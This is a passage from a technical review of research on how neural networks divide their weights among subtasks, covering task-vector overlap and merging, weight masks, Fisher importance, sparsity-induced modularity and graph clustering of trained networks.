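What the related tasks share is harder to determine. With plain gradient descent, each training example changes a matrix by an error signal multiplied by the layer's input, so the input directions of an update come from the inputs. Two datasets of digit images could therefore produce similar input directions even if their labels had nothing in common. Fine-tuning on MNIST with random labels would show how much of the overlap comes from similar images alone.

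### Removing one common subspace

To merge the eight models, Xia removed from each task's update the 16 strongest input directions of each of the other seven tasks, up to 112 per matrix. Adding the remaining updates to the base model gave an average accuracy of 89.45%, compared with 75.23% for task arithmetic.

As a control, Xia replaced the separate subspaces with a common one. This version adds up all eight updates, finds the 16 strongest input directions of the sum, and removes those directions from every update. It reached 86.51%, so removing one common subspace accounts for 11.3 of the 14.2 points gained over task arithmetic.

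A simple model suggests why this helps. In it, every update is *c* + *s*ᵢ, where *c* is common to all tasks and *s*ᵢ is specific to one. Task arithmetic worked best with λ = 0.2 in Xia's tests, and adding eight updates at that strength gives 1.6*c* but only 0.2*s*ᵢ for each task. Removing *c* first lets us add each *s*ᵢ at full strength.

The remaining 2.94 points are consistent with particular pairs of tasks conflicting in particular directions. But the control also removes only 16 directions, instead of up to 112. Enlarging the common subspace to 32 directions lowered accuracy to 84.94%, so removing more directions doesn't help by itself, at least between 16 and 32. Xia acknowledges that the control doesn't isolate the effect of pairwise structure.

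The same method failed on eight fine-tunes of the language model RoBERTa-large, even though their overlap was similar to that of the image models. The mean overlap was 0.142, about nine times chance, compared with 0.179 for the image models. But removing the shared directions gave an average score of 31.43, worse than the 39.76 from adding the updates at full strength. The removed directions may have contained something that every language task needed, but Xia couldn't separate this from other differences between the two experiments, such as architecture and training objective.

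### Does overlap predict transfer between dialogue games?

If two tasks share circuitry, practice on one might help with the other. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine text games. In Taboo, for example, one player gives clues to a word without using forbidden words, and the other guesses it. Other games involve describing grids of characters or exploring a simulated house. Counting each role as a separate task gave 15 tasks.

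One experiment fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on 585 transcripts for each task, then compared the five strongest input directions in each of 96 feed-forward matrices. The average overlap was 0.406 between two roles in the same game and 0.239 between tasks from different games, compared with a chance level of 0.0015. Same-game overlap was higher in all 96 matrices.

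This result is consistent, but it may not reflect a shared skill. The two roles in a game share its rules, vocabulary and format, and Altaf's runs on scrambled Wikipedia articles showed that shared text can raise similarity even when there is little shared skill.

Momentè and colleagues measured transfer by having each fine-tuned model play all 15 roles and comparing its scores with the base model's. They selected five pairs of tasks to compare transfer directly with the weights. Changes in score are on a 100-point scale.

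| Task A | Task B | Cosine | Overlap | Train on A, test on B | Train on B, test on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a grid for someone to draw | Ask questions to find out if two grids match | 0.129 | 0.447 | +10.0 | +6.9 |
| Give clues in Taboo | Guess in Taboo | 0.074 | 0.357 | −13.3 | −12.5 |
| Describe a grid for someone to draw | Describe a grid for someone to pick out | 0.023 | 0.165 | +20.0 | −12.9 |
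| Ask questions to find out if two grids match | Pick out a described grid | 0.022 | 0.133 | +5.0 | −15.0 |
| Describe a grid for someone to draw | Pick out a described grid | 0.020 | 0.127 | 0.0 | +3.7 |

The two pairs with the highest overlap had opposite results. Training on either grid task in the first row helped with the other, while training on either Taboo role made the model worse at the other. In the third row, transfer was strongly positive in one direction and negative in the other. Overlap and cosine can't reflect that difference because they are symmetric.

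Momentè and colleagues conclude that similarity in weights identifies the game and role a model trained on, but doesn't explain transfer. Five selected pairs are too few to rule out a weaker relationship across all 105. The scores are also noisy, since each task had about 20 test games and a ten-point change may be a difference of two games. Still, the Taboo result shows that high overlap doesn't guarantee that training on one task will help with the other.

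Training on the target task wasn't always best. In Codenames, one player gives a clue that links several words. Training on giving these clues raised the clue-giving score by 27 points, but training on picking out a grid from its description raised it by 44.

### The same maths problems with different training methods

The training objective can change the directions of a weight update even when the task stays the same. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) used six methods to train rank-32 LoRA modules for the language model Qwen3-4B on maths solutions written by a stronger model. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate every solution, including incorrect ones.

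The table compares SFT with the other five. The angles are principal angles between the ten strongest output directions of each pair of updates, and each value is the median over 144 attention matrices.

| Method | How it uses the solutions | Cosine with SFT | Smallest angle | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) | Imitates only correct solutions | 0.977 | 6.7° | 36° |
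| RIFT | Weights solutions by correctness | 0.967 | 8.2° | 40° |
| Offline GRPO | Weights each solution by how it compares with others for the same problem | about 0.74 | 18.5° | 76° |
| DFT | Gives more weight to tokens that the model already finds likely | 0.572 | 26.7° | 85° |
| DPO | Prefers a correct solution to an incorrect one | about 0.06 | 54.6° | 90° |

Leaving out the incorrect solutions hardly changed the direction of the update. DFT changed it much more, even though it used the same solutions as SFT and no information about which were correct. SFT and DFT also had the same learning rate and random seed, so this is fairly clean evidence that the objective alone can change the update's direction.

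The DPO comparison is less controlled. DPO used about 1,800 pairs of solutions, while the other methods used about 75,000 solutions, and its learning rate was ten times smaller. Nikolich and colleagues found that a tenfold change in learning rate reduced the cosine between two otherwise identical runs to about 0.55. The DPO update was also 13 times smaller than the SFT update. Still, the two updates weren't completely unrelated, since the smallest angle between them was 54.6 degrees, compared with roughly 80 degrees for random sets of ten directions in matrices of this size.

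The two methods also had different effects on the model's abilities, even though both used maths problems from the same source. On a standard set of grade-school maths problems, the original model scored 94.0%. SFT lowered this to 87.6%, while a DPO run scored 94.2%.

The cosines and angles in such a comparison also depend on the starting point. Nikolich and colleagues used the same random seed, and therefore the same initial LoRA matrix *A*, for their main runs. In one set of experiments, SFT and RFT had a cosine of 0.996 at a fixed seed, while two runs of the same method with different seeds had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. Changing the seed rotated the update far more than changing from SFT to RFT did.

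The two runs, trained with different seeds, differed almost entirely on the input side, as expected from Pulici and colleagues' argument about random *A* matrices. Their strongest output directions had a cosine of 0.99, while their strongest input directions had a cosine of 0.07. The runs had no loss barrier between them, which suggests they had learned much the same solution. With LoRA, a comparison of two subtasks should therefore use the same initial *A* in both runs or rely mainly on the output side.

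Training on the same fixed text also makes the methods' weight updates more similar. In online GRPO, the model learns from solutions it writes during training. Its update had a cosine similarity of 0.025 with the SFT update, compared with about 0.74 for offline GRPO. The online run was shorter, at 600 steps instead of 1,000, but Nikolich and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the change in training text.

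### Separating the task from the environment

A robot that learns to stack cubes under a new camera angle has to learn about the angle and may also learn more about stacking. If its weight update is the sum of a task part and an environment part, subtraction should separate them. Kang and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The base model could already perform 40 simulated tasks from the usual camera position.

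Their procedure is:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on a task in the original environment.
2. Fine-tune another copy on the same task in the new environment.
3. Subtract the first update from the second, which should cancel the task part.
4. Multiply the difference by 0.8 and add it to the base model.

In the simulations, each fine-tuning run used one demonstration of a single task in each of five scenes. Kang and colleagues then tested all 40 tasks from new camera positions. The table shows success rates for small, medium and large changes in viewpoint.

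| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 88.3% | 63.9% | 11.3% |
| Base model plus whole update from the new environment | 43.4% | 33.3% | 17.8% |
| Base model plus environment part | 92.0% | 80.8% | 64.4% |

Adding the whole update usually made the model worse, because it learned the few demonstrated tasks at the expense of the others. Adding only the environment part helped at every viewpoint. The method behind these results also ignores output directions of the first update that don't align with the second, and it reduces the change in layers where the updates disagree. Plain subtraction without these refinements averaged 78.1%, compared with 79.1% for the full method.

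The improvement depended on subtracting an update for the right task. At the medium viewpoint, subtracting an update for the same task gave 80.8%, compared with 69.0% for the most similar other task. Two random choices gave 62.7% and 57.7%, both below the base model's 63.9%. This is good evidence that updates for the same task share something across environments.

The environment part was also specific to its viewpoint. The part extracted from the medium viewpoint change gave 10.9% at the large change, slightly below the base model, so adding just any update of this kind doesn't produce the benefit. On a real robot arm, one new demonstration of cube stacking raised average success across five tasks from 43.3% to 81.7%, with 12 attempts per task.

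Kang and colleagues also tested the additive model directly on 16 updates, one for each combination of four tasks and four environments. They estimated each update as

task average + environment average − overall average

and found that this combined estimate aligned better with the real update than any of the averages alone. However, each average includes the update that it is meant to predict. That update makes up a quarter of the task average but 7/16 of the combined estimate. Even if all 16 updates were equally large and completely unrelated, the alignment score would be 0.50 for the task average and 0.66 for the combined estimate. Leaving the target update out of the averages would make this a much better test.

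The subtraction experiments are more convincing, but they don't show that tasks and environments use separate circuits. The "task part" is whatever two narrow fine-tunes have in common, which may include damage to the other 35 or more tasks. Subtraction would cancel that damage even if the remaining change affected the same units.

### Shared and specific parts of image-task vectors

Damirchi and colleagues split updates by direction instead, using only the weights. For two tasks, their method from December 2025 works on each layer as follows:

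1. Find the output directions *U*₁ and *U*₂ of the two updates and form the projections *P*₁ = *U*₁*U*₁ᵀ and *P*₂ = *U*₂*U*₂ᵀ.
2. Multiply the projections. A direction that belongs to both subspaces passes through *P*₁*P*₂ unchanged, while one that belongs to only one of them shrinks or disappears.
3. Keep the eigenvectors of *P*₁*P*₂ with eigenvalues above 0.85.
4. Project each update onto those directions to get its shared part, and subtract that from the update to get its specific part.

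The eigenvalues are the squared cosines of the principal angles, so a threshold of 0.85 accepts angles of up to about 23 degrees. The result depends on how many directions one keeps for each update. If *U*₁ included every possible output direction, *P*₁ would leave everything unchanged, and the method would count all of the second update as shared.

Damirchi and colleagues tested the parts by adding them back to CLIP. They used each of ten image datasets in turn as the target, left out that dataset's own task vector, and trained only the strengths of the remaining vectors or their parts.

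| What they added to the model | Average accuracy on the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.66% |
| Whole task vectors | 58.32% |
| Specific parts only | 55.29% |
| Shared parts only | 61.51% |

The shared parts transferred best, as expected if they contain abilities that several tasks need. But there is one shared part for every pair of task vectors, so ten vectors produce 45 shared parts. Training therefore had many more strengths to adjust, which could explain some of the advantage. The specific parts also helped, scoring an average of 8.6 points above the unchanged model.

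A smaller experiment by Damirchi and colleagues avoids the problem of extra strengths. They split the MNIST and SVHN vectors into shared and specific parts, then added one part at a time to a model that they tested on traffic signs. The shared part improved accuracy more than either whole vector did, while the specific parts had little effect. This fits Xia's measurements, in which MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB overlapped strongly. Together, the two results are better evidence than the overlap alone that the fine-tunes share something useful, but they don't show whether it is a circuit for reading digits or a more general adjustment to images of simple symbols.

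In language models, the part of an update specific to one fine-tune can be more useful than the part it shares with others. Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on toxic text and compared the update with those of seven public fine-tunes on subjects such as physics and Roman history. They wanted to subtract the toxicity without damaging the model's other abilities. Subtracting the whole toxic update lowered the score on a toxicity benchmark from 79.1 to 73.1 and average accuracy on general tasks from 35.9% to 31.5%. Subtracting only the specific part lowered the toxicity score to 32.1 and kept general accuracy above 34%.

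Which part of an update counts as specific depends on the models being compared. Damirchi and colleagues found that subtracting the specific part hurt performance on the general tasks most when they used only two models' updates to find it, and less as they included more models.

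## Which weights inside one network serve which subtask?

Comparing updates misses weights that a subtask uses but fine-tuning did not change. To find these weights in a single network that performs several subtasks, researchers either calculate how sensitive the network's answers are to each weight, or remove weights and check what the network can still do.

### Importance from gradients

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, wanted to train a network on one task after another without losing the earlier ones. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that earlier tasks rely on, so it needs a measure of each weight's importance. They used the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

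*F*ᵢ = average over examples of (∂ log *p*(*y*|*x*) / ∂*w*ᵢ)²

Here *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the network assigns to answer *y* for input *x*. *F*ᵢ is large if a small change to the weight *w*ᵢ would noticeably change that probability. Calculating *F*ᵢ takes little compute. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 examples gave a reasonably stable estimate for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

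Two tasks give two lists of importances for the same weights. Scale each list so that it adds up to 1, and call the results *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ. The overlap that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used then simplifies to

Fisher overlap = Σᵢ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ)

The overlap is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if no weight matters to both tasks. The overlap is 0.5 if one task depends equally on weights 1 and 2 and the other depends equally on weights 2 and 3.

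Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied this to MNIST digits with shuffled pixels, where each task uses its own fixed shuffle. When two tasks differed only in an 8 × 8 square in the middle of the image, the network used similar weights for both in every layer. When the shuffle covered a 26 × 26 square, which is most of the image, the overlap was low in the early layers but still high near the output. This makes sense because the two tasks had very different inputs but the same ten labels. However, elastic weight consolidation discourages changes to the old task's weights during training on a new one, so a network that learned both tasks at once might divide its weights differently.

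Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested whether the importances were right. They trained a network to play the video game Breakout and added noise to its weights. The network coped better with noise concentrated in the weights of low importance than with noise spread evenly, so the measure does partly distinguish important weights from unimportant ones. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the measure, did as much damage as noise concentrated in the weights of low importance. They concluded that the measure underestimates how much some weights matter.

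Gradients describe only the effect of very small changes to the weights. A network that is almost certain of its answer has small gradients for nearly every weight, yet deleting one of those weights could still change the answer. Two tasks can therefore have a low Fisher overlap even when they need some of the same weights.

### Learning a mask for each subtask

Csordás and colleagues instead search for a mask that keeps only the weights a subtask needs. Their method works as follows:

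1. Train the network on all the subtasks, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a score *l*ᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping it to 1/(1 + *e*^(−*l*ᵢ)). This probability starts at 0.9.
3. Run the network on examples of one subtask, deciding at random whether to keep or drop each weight according to its probability.
4. Adjust the scores to reduce the error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores. The penalty pushes out weights that don't help.
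5. After many rounds, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.
6. Go back to the full network and repeat the search for the next subtask.

The mask either keeps each weight unchanged or drops it, because a mask that could also rescale weights might change what the network computes. This all-or-nothing decision has no useful gradient, so the method adjusts the scores using the gradient of a smooth curve in place of the jump from 0 to 1.

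Two masks can then be compared with the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Csordás and colleagues also divide the number in both masks by the size of the smaller mask. This second measure matters when the masks have very different sizes. The multiplication mask is 3.8 times as large as the addition mask, so even if it contained every addition weight, the IoU would be only 1/3.8, or 0.26, while the second measure would be 1.

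Masks, like subspaces, can overlap by chance. If two masks keep random fractions *p* and *q* of a layer's weights, their IoU is about *pq*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*). This is 0.05 if both masks keep 10% of the weights, but 0.82 if both keep 90%. A penalty that is too weak therefore makes any two subtasks appear to share most of their weights, while one that is too strong removes weights the subtask needs. To choose the penalty, Csordás and colleagues train a mask on the whole task, raise the penalty until accuracy starts to fall, then reduce it slightly.

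The masks were reproducible. Two masks trained for the same pair of image classes in the same network had an average IoU of 93%. But the amount of sharing also changed with the size of the network, even among networks that were all large enough for the task. The researchers therefore put more weight on which abilities the network loses when a mask's weights are removed than on the percentage shared.

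### Adding, multiplying and adding twice

For a feedforward network that adds or multiplies two-digit numbers, the masks gave these accuracies:

| Weights kept | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Addition mask | 100% | 0% |
| Multiplication mask | 1% | 100% |
| All except the addition mask | 13% | 69% |
| All except the multiplication mask | 20% | 17% |

The addition mask is clearly specialised. With only the weights in that mask, the network tended to add the numbers even when the input specified multiplication. Removing the addition weights mostly preserves multiplication, but removing the much larger set of multiplication weights severely impairs both operations, so the last two rows don't show a double dissociation. In a recurrent network (an LSTM), removing either set left at most 6% accuracy on either operation.

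Csordás and colleagues then had a network perform the same operation twice. It had to output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One adder could compute both sums if the network used it for one pair at a time, so they gave the feedforward network only one pair per run.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
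| Feedforward | Mask for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Mask for *c* + *d* | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Mask for *a* + *b* | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Mask for *c* + *d* | 99% | 2% |

The two subtasks here show a clear double dissociation, even though they are the same function. The network had learned addition separately for each sum. Some of this separation comes from the separate inputs and outputs, since the first and last layers have no weights that both sums could use. But when Csordás and colleagues restored those layers and removed only the hidden weights for one sum, the feedforward network scored 7% on that sum and 62% on the other. Removing the other sum's hidden weights gave nearly the same result in reverse.

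They also checked that the method can detect sharing. They copied the input and output weights for one pair of numbers to the other pair, so the hidden layers received identical signals for both. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in the hidden layers.

Two different operations shared weights where they had common inputs and outputs, but two copies of the same operation shared few weights when their inputs and outputs were separate. Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing makes reuse difficult. To reuse an adder, the network must deliver *c* and *d* to it in the same encoding as *a* and *b*, then send the result to a different place. An ordinary network must do this with the same kind of weights that perform the addition, and training rarely finds such a solution.

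Shuffled MNIST digits gave a similar result. A new first layer is enough to undo a new shuffle, so the later layers could be the same for every task. But when Csordás and colleagues trained one network on 11 shuffles in sequence, each with its own mask, new tasks shared less than 20% of their weights with earlier ones until the network ran out of free weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found substantial reuse near the output on the same kind of task. One likely reason for the difference is that Csordás and colleagues froze the used weights and gave each new task fresh random ones, whereas Kirkpatrick and colleagues used elastic weight consolidation, which continues training from the old weights. When Csordás and colleagues started each new mask with a strong preference for old weights, the later layers shared much more.

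*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) found far more sharing in a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards a crab, a shell or an octopus. The tasks use the same sensors and movements and differ only in a label that names the target. About 1.5% of the weights distinguished between tasks, and about 85% of those connected the label to the first hidden layer.

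This fits the idea that sharing follows inputs and outputs, but two features of the study exaggerate the sharing. The masks removed only about a third of the weights, and two random masks that each keep two-thirds of the weights would have an IoU of 0.5. The full network also hadn't learned the tasks very well and performed about equally on all of them, and a network that makes little use of its target needs few weights to tell the targets apart.

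### Two parts of one judgement

Addition and multiplication are alternative subtasks, but Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, studied subtasks that a network has to combine in a single answer. In one task, the network sees four images, each containing two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the network must pick the image that breaks this rule. It could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn a template for the combination.

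Lepori and colleagues trained networks on such tasks to nearly perfect accuracy, froze them, and searched for a mask for each part. They then tested each mask in two ways. If a network is modular, keeping only its "inside" weights should make it do better when the odd image breaks the "inside" rule than when it breaks the "touching" rule. Removing those weights and restoring the rest should produce the opposite result.

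Every mask passed the first test on average, but fewer passed the second. In ResNet-50, an image network, removing a part's weights reliably hurt performance on that part more than on the other in three of six cases. For example, when the rule combined touching with the number of shapes, the weights for touching formed a compact set, but those for number seemed more spread out. In a small version of BERT, which had to check grammatical agreement between two words, the difference was reliable in three of four cases. Starting from pretrained weights made the language results more consistent but had no clear effect on the image networks.

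Lepori and colleagues also measured mask overlap in one ResNet-50 that had to check "inside" and "number". They trained three masks for each subtask, which gives a baseline much like repeat-run similarity. To compare the two subtasks, they used only the weights that appeared in all three masks for each.

| Masks compared | IoU in ten convolutional layers | IoU in the final two layers |
|---|---|---|
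| Three masks for "inside" | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Three masks for "number" | 0.13 to 0.37 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| "Inside" and "number" | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.24 to 0.32 |

In every layer, masks for different parts overlap less than masks for the same part. The masks for "inside" kept about 27% of the weights and those for "number" about 15%, and two random masks of these sizes would have an IoU of 0.11. In the convolutional layers, the two parts share roughly as many weights as random masks would, and in the final layers they share somewhat more than that. The masks for "number" are much less stable than those for "inside", but they still overlap more than three random masks of that size, which would have an IoU below 0.01, so the search is partly reproducible.

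### Why the networks of Lepori and colleagues look more modular

The findings of Lepori and colleagues only partly conflict with those of Csordás and colleagues. Csordás and colleagues' main negative result was that networks don't reuse one set of weights for the same function in two places. Lepori and colleagues studied whether networks use separate weights for different functions, and both studies found at least partial separation there. Lepori and colleagues describe their work as extending the addition and multiplication result to more complex tasks.

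The two groups also trained their masks differently. Csordás and colleagues trained the addition mask only on sums, which the full network already answered correctly. Lepori and colleagues trained the "inside" mask on images labeled by whether one shape was inside the other, regardless of whether they touched, but the full network had learned to reject images where the shapes didn't touch. This training directly rewarded dropping weights that detect touching, which makes success on Lepori and colleagues' first test much less surprising.

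They also chose the search settings differently. For each network and each part, they tried 24 combinations of settings and kept the one for which removing the mask produced the largest gap between the two parts on validation data. This finds modular structure if it exists, but also favours results that look modular. Csordás and colleagues adjusted the penalty using accuracy alone.

Finally, in 16 of the 18 combinations of ResNet-50 network and part, the best setting left at least the first half of the network's stages unmasked. If both parts use the same edge and shape detectors in those early stages, the comparison can't show it. This doesn't explain the BERT results, because 21 of the 24 BERT combinations masked the whole network.

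None of these studies varied the choices one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. A useful test would be to choose the masks for addition and multiplication the way Lepori and colleagues did and see how much more modular the same network appeared.

### Five arithmetic rules and a sparsity penalty

Training can also make a network more modular. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks with three hidden layers to calculate *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*) from the same two seven-bit numbers. Each calculation had its own seven outputs for the last seven bits of the answer. The training loss included a penalty on the average absolute value of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero.

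Shi and colleagues deleted each of the network's 194,700 weights in turn, measured how much the outputs for each rule changed, and put the weight back, rather than searching for a mask. For each rule, they selected at most the top quarter of the weights in every matrix, leaving out any with almost no effect. They repeated the experiment in 30 training runs. Keeping only the weights selected for a rule largely preserved performance on that rule and reduced it on the others. Many weights in the early layers mattered to several rules, while those in later layers more often mattered to only one.

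To measure specialisation, they calculated what share of a weight's total importance belongs to each rule. If the shares are *p*₁ to *p*₅, the weight's score is

*z* = (*p*₁² + … + *p*₅² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight's score is 1 if it matters to only one rule, 0.375 if it matters equally to two, and 0 if it matters equally to all five. A layer's score is the average over its selected weights, with important weights counting for more.

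Without the penalty, the median scores in the three hidden layers were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28. At a penalty strength of 5, the score in the last hidden layer rose from 0.52 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.88 after 5,000. The first layer remained much less specialised. The stronger penalty also made the selected sets much smaller with little loss of accuracy. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks them without favouring exact zeros, gave larger, less accurate and less specialised sets.

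The high scores therefore come from networks trained to be sparse, and ordinary training produced much less specialisation in the same architecture. The accuracy figures also need some care, because they are based on the share of correct bits, and a network that ignores its input can get at least half the bits right. Shi and colleagues then divide this share by the accuracy of the full network, which for *a*(*a* + *b*) was as low as 78% of bits in one run. They also selected and tested the weights on the same examples.

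The change from shared early layers to specialised late ones is the reverse of what Kirkpatrick and colleagues found, but the inputs and outputs of the tasks are reversed too:

| Study | Inputs | Outputs | Where tasks shared most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkpatrick and colleagues, shuffled digits | Different | Same | Near the output |
| Shi and colleagues, five rules | Same | Different | Near the input |
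| Csordás and colleagues, addition and multiplication | Same | Same | At both ends |
| Csordás and colleagues, two sums | Different | Different | Little sharing |
| Liu and colleagues, three targets | Same except for the label | Same | Almost everywhere |

These studies used different networks and different ways of finding important weights, so the table is only suggestive. The experiment with two sums is the table's best evidence because it kept the function the same.

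### Recombining the parts

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the selected weights work outside their original setting. They ran a copy of the network containing only the addition weights, rounded its output to bits, and passed the result, along with the original *a*, to a copy containing only the multiplication weights. This calculates (*a* + *b*) × *a*, one of the five rules, without the weights selected for the whole rule. A second arrangement calculated *a*² and *ab* separately and passed them to the addition copy.

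Without retraining, both arrangements matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on *a*(*a* + *b*) at penalty strengths of 5 and 10. This is good evidence that the selected weights perform real addition and multiplication, since they also worked on intermediate results that another copy had produced.

Recombining the isolated parts is weaker evidence for modularity because Shi and colleagues did the routing themselves, which Csordás and colleagues found networks struggle to learn. The complete network could also add two numbers, and one could feed its answer back in and read off the product in the same way. Shi and colleagues did not report how the isolated parts compared with the complete network on this task, so it is unclear whether isolating them made them easier to recombine. The arrangements also worked in networks trained without the penalty, though with much larger sets of weights.

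### Can a mask create a subnetwork?

A mask search may build a subnetwork that the full network never used, even though every weight in it comes from that network. Suppose a network's output is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₂, where the last two terms come from different hidden units and always cancel, so the network returns *x*₁. A search for an adder could remove the unit that supplies −*x*₂, and the remaining weights would compute *x*₁ + *x*₂.

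This can happen on a larger scale. Zhou and colleagues showed in 2019 that a well-chosen mask can make a network with random, untrained weights perform surprisingly well. Csordás and colleagues, who cite this result, think their own masks are less vulnerable to this problem because they apply them to trained networks and search for subtasks those networks already perform.

To test this, they applied a mask to only the early or only the late layers and left the others unmasked. If the search had created a new computation, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, but the large feedforward network with two sums did much worse when they masked its early layers. A smaller version did not have this problem, so they suspect that the large network combines several redundant pathways, and that masking only the early layers cut some of them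 in half.

Lepori and colleagues repeated their mask search on networks with random weights and again found subnetworks that performed one part of the task better than the other. Good performance by a subnetwork is therefore not enough to show that the trained network uses it.

Removing the weights that a mask selected gave a different result. In random ResNet-50 networks, accuracy fell to chance on both parts. In random BERT networks, accuracy was often higher on the part the mask was trained for than on the other part, which is the opposite of what a modular network should show. All four BERT cases differed significantly from the random networks, but only three of the six ResNet-50 cases did. For "inside" and "touching", neither part differed significantly from the random control.

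The control is useful but incomplete. A random network usually can't do the task even with all its weights, so we would expect it to fail after losing some. Lepori and colleagues also reused the search settings that had produced the largest gaps in the trained networks, instead of choosing the best settings for the random ones. A stricter control would use networks trained on an unrelated task and search for the best settings for those networks.

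Liu and colleagues trained their masks to reproduce the full network's outputs, including its mistakes, instead of the correct answers. This makes the search less likely to produce a new solution that the full network doesn't use, because a subnetwork is penalised wherever its outputs differ from the full network's, even if they are better.

Shi and colleagues selected weights by deleting them one at a time, which avoids the search because it measures each weight's effect while the rest of the network is intact. But this method can miss weights that substitute for each other. If either of two weights is enough on its own, deleting one changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

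Redundancy is a problem for learned masks as well. When Csordás and colleagues removed only the hidden weights in one sum's mask from the feedforward network, leaving the input and output layers intact, accuracy stayed around 90% on both sums. The hidden layers must have contained other weights that could do the same job. A mask therefore identifies one set of weights sufficient for a subtask, and there may be others. Two masks that share few weights could even be different selections from a pool of weights that either subtask could use.

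## Can modules be found in the weights without naming the subtasks first?

A mask search can only find the weights for a subtask that someone has already named. If nobody knows how a network divides up its task, the search has to start from the weights. One way is to group units that are strongly connected to one another. A newer way is to split the weight matrices into simple pieces and check which pieces the network needs for each input.

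### Grouping the units

Daniel Filan and colleagues applied graph clustering to trained networks in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). Filan's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), describes the method and later results in detail. Each unit, including the input pixels and the outputs, is a node in a graph. An edge joins each pair of units in neighbouring layers, weighted by the absolute value of the network weight between them.

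The normalised cut, or n-cut, scores a division of the units into *k* groups *X*₁ to *X*ₖ:

n-cut = Σᵢ *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) / vol(*X*ᵢ)

*W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group *i*. The volume, vol(*X*ᵢ), is the sum of the weights of all the edges at each unit in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated.

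The n-cut is easier to interpret when divided by *k*. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of its units' connections at random, with stronger connections more likely to be picked, n-cut/*k* is the probability that the connection leaves the group.

For example, suppose inputs *a* and *b* feed hidden units *c* and *d*. The edges *a*–*c* and *b*–*d* have weight 9, and the edges *a*–*d* and *b*–*c* have weight 1. If the groups are {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*}, edges with a total weight of 2 leave each group, and each group has a volume of 20. The n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2, and a tenth of the connection weight runs between the groups. Pairing *a* with *d* and *b* with *c* instead gives an n-cut of 1.8.

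Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so Filan uses an approximation called spectral clustering:

1. Put the edge weights in a matrix *A*, and each unit's total edge weight on the diagonal of a matrix *D*.
2. Compute the *k* eigenvectors of *D*⁻¹(*D* − *A*) with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Give each unit *k* coordinates, which are its entries in those eigenvectors.
4. Group the units whose coordinates are close together.

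This works because these eigenvectors tend to have similar entries for strongly connected units. If the network consisted of *k* completely disconnected parts, all units in the same part would have the same coordinates.

A low n-cut alone is weak evidence of modules, because any network with a few large weights and many zeros is easier to cut. Filan therefore shuffles the weights within each layer and clusters the shuffled copies the same way. The trained network is relatively clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of the shuffled copies.

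### How clusterable are trained networks?

Filan's main experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. After ordinary training, pruning gradually set 90% of the weights to zero. Some networks were also trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each training step.

The table shows n-cut/*k*, the share of connection weight that leaves its group, for networks trained on MNIST digits. Each figure for trained networks is an average over ten networks.

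| Number of groups | Without dropout | Shuffled copies | With dropout | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 51.1% | 46.0% | 51.0% |
| 7 | 65.1% | 67.3% | 60.3% | 67.3% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 74.0% | 66.9% | 74.2% |

With ten groups, each of the 20 trained networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled copies. The effect is statistically clear but small. Even with dropout, two-thirds of the connection weight runs between groups, so the groups are far from independent.

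When the networks were split into two groups, none was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies, possibly because the best way to split a layered network in two is to separate the early layers from the late ones. Shuffling the weights within each layer doesn't change the total weight of the connections cut by that split. The two groups would then be stages of processing rather than separate subtasks.

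Pruning lowered the n-cut of these networks, and dropout lowered it further, both absolutely and relative to shuffled copies. The results for convolutional image networks were less consistent. Pruning didn't make small ones relatively clusterable. Larger ones trained on CIFAR-10 usually weren't relatively clusterable unless they had both dropout and pruning. But six well-known ImageNet classifiers trained by other researchers were all relatively clusterable.

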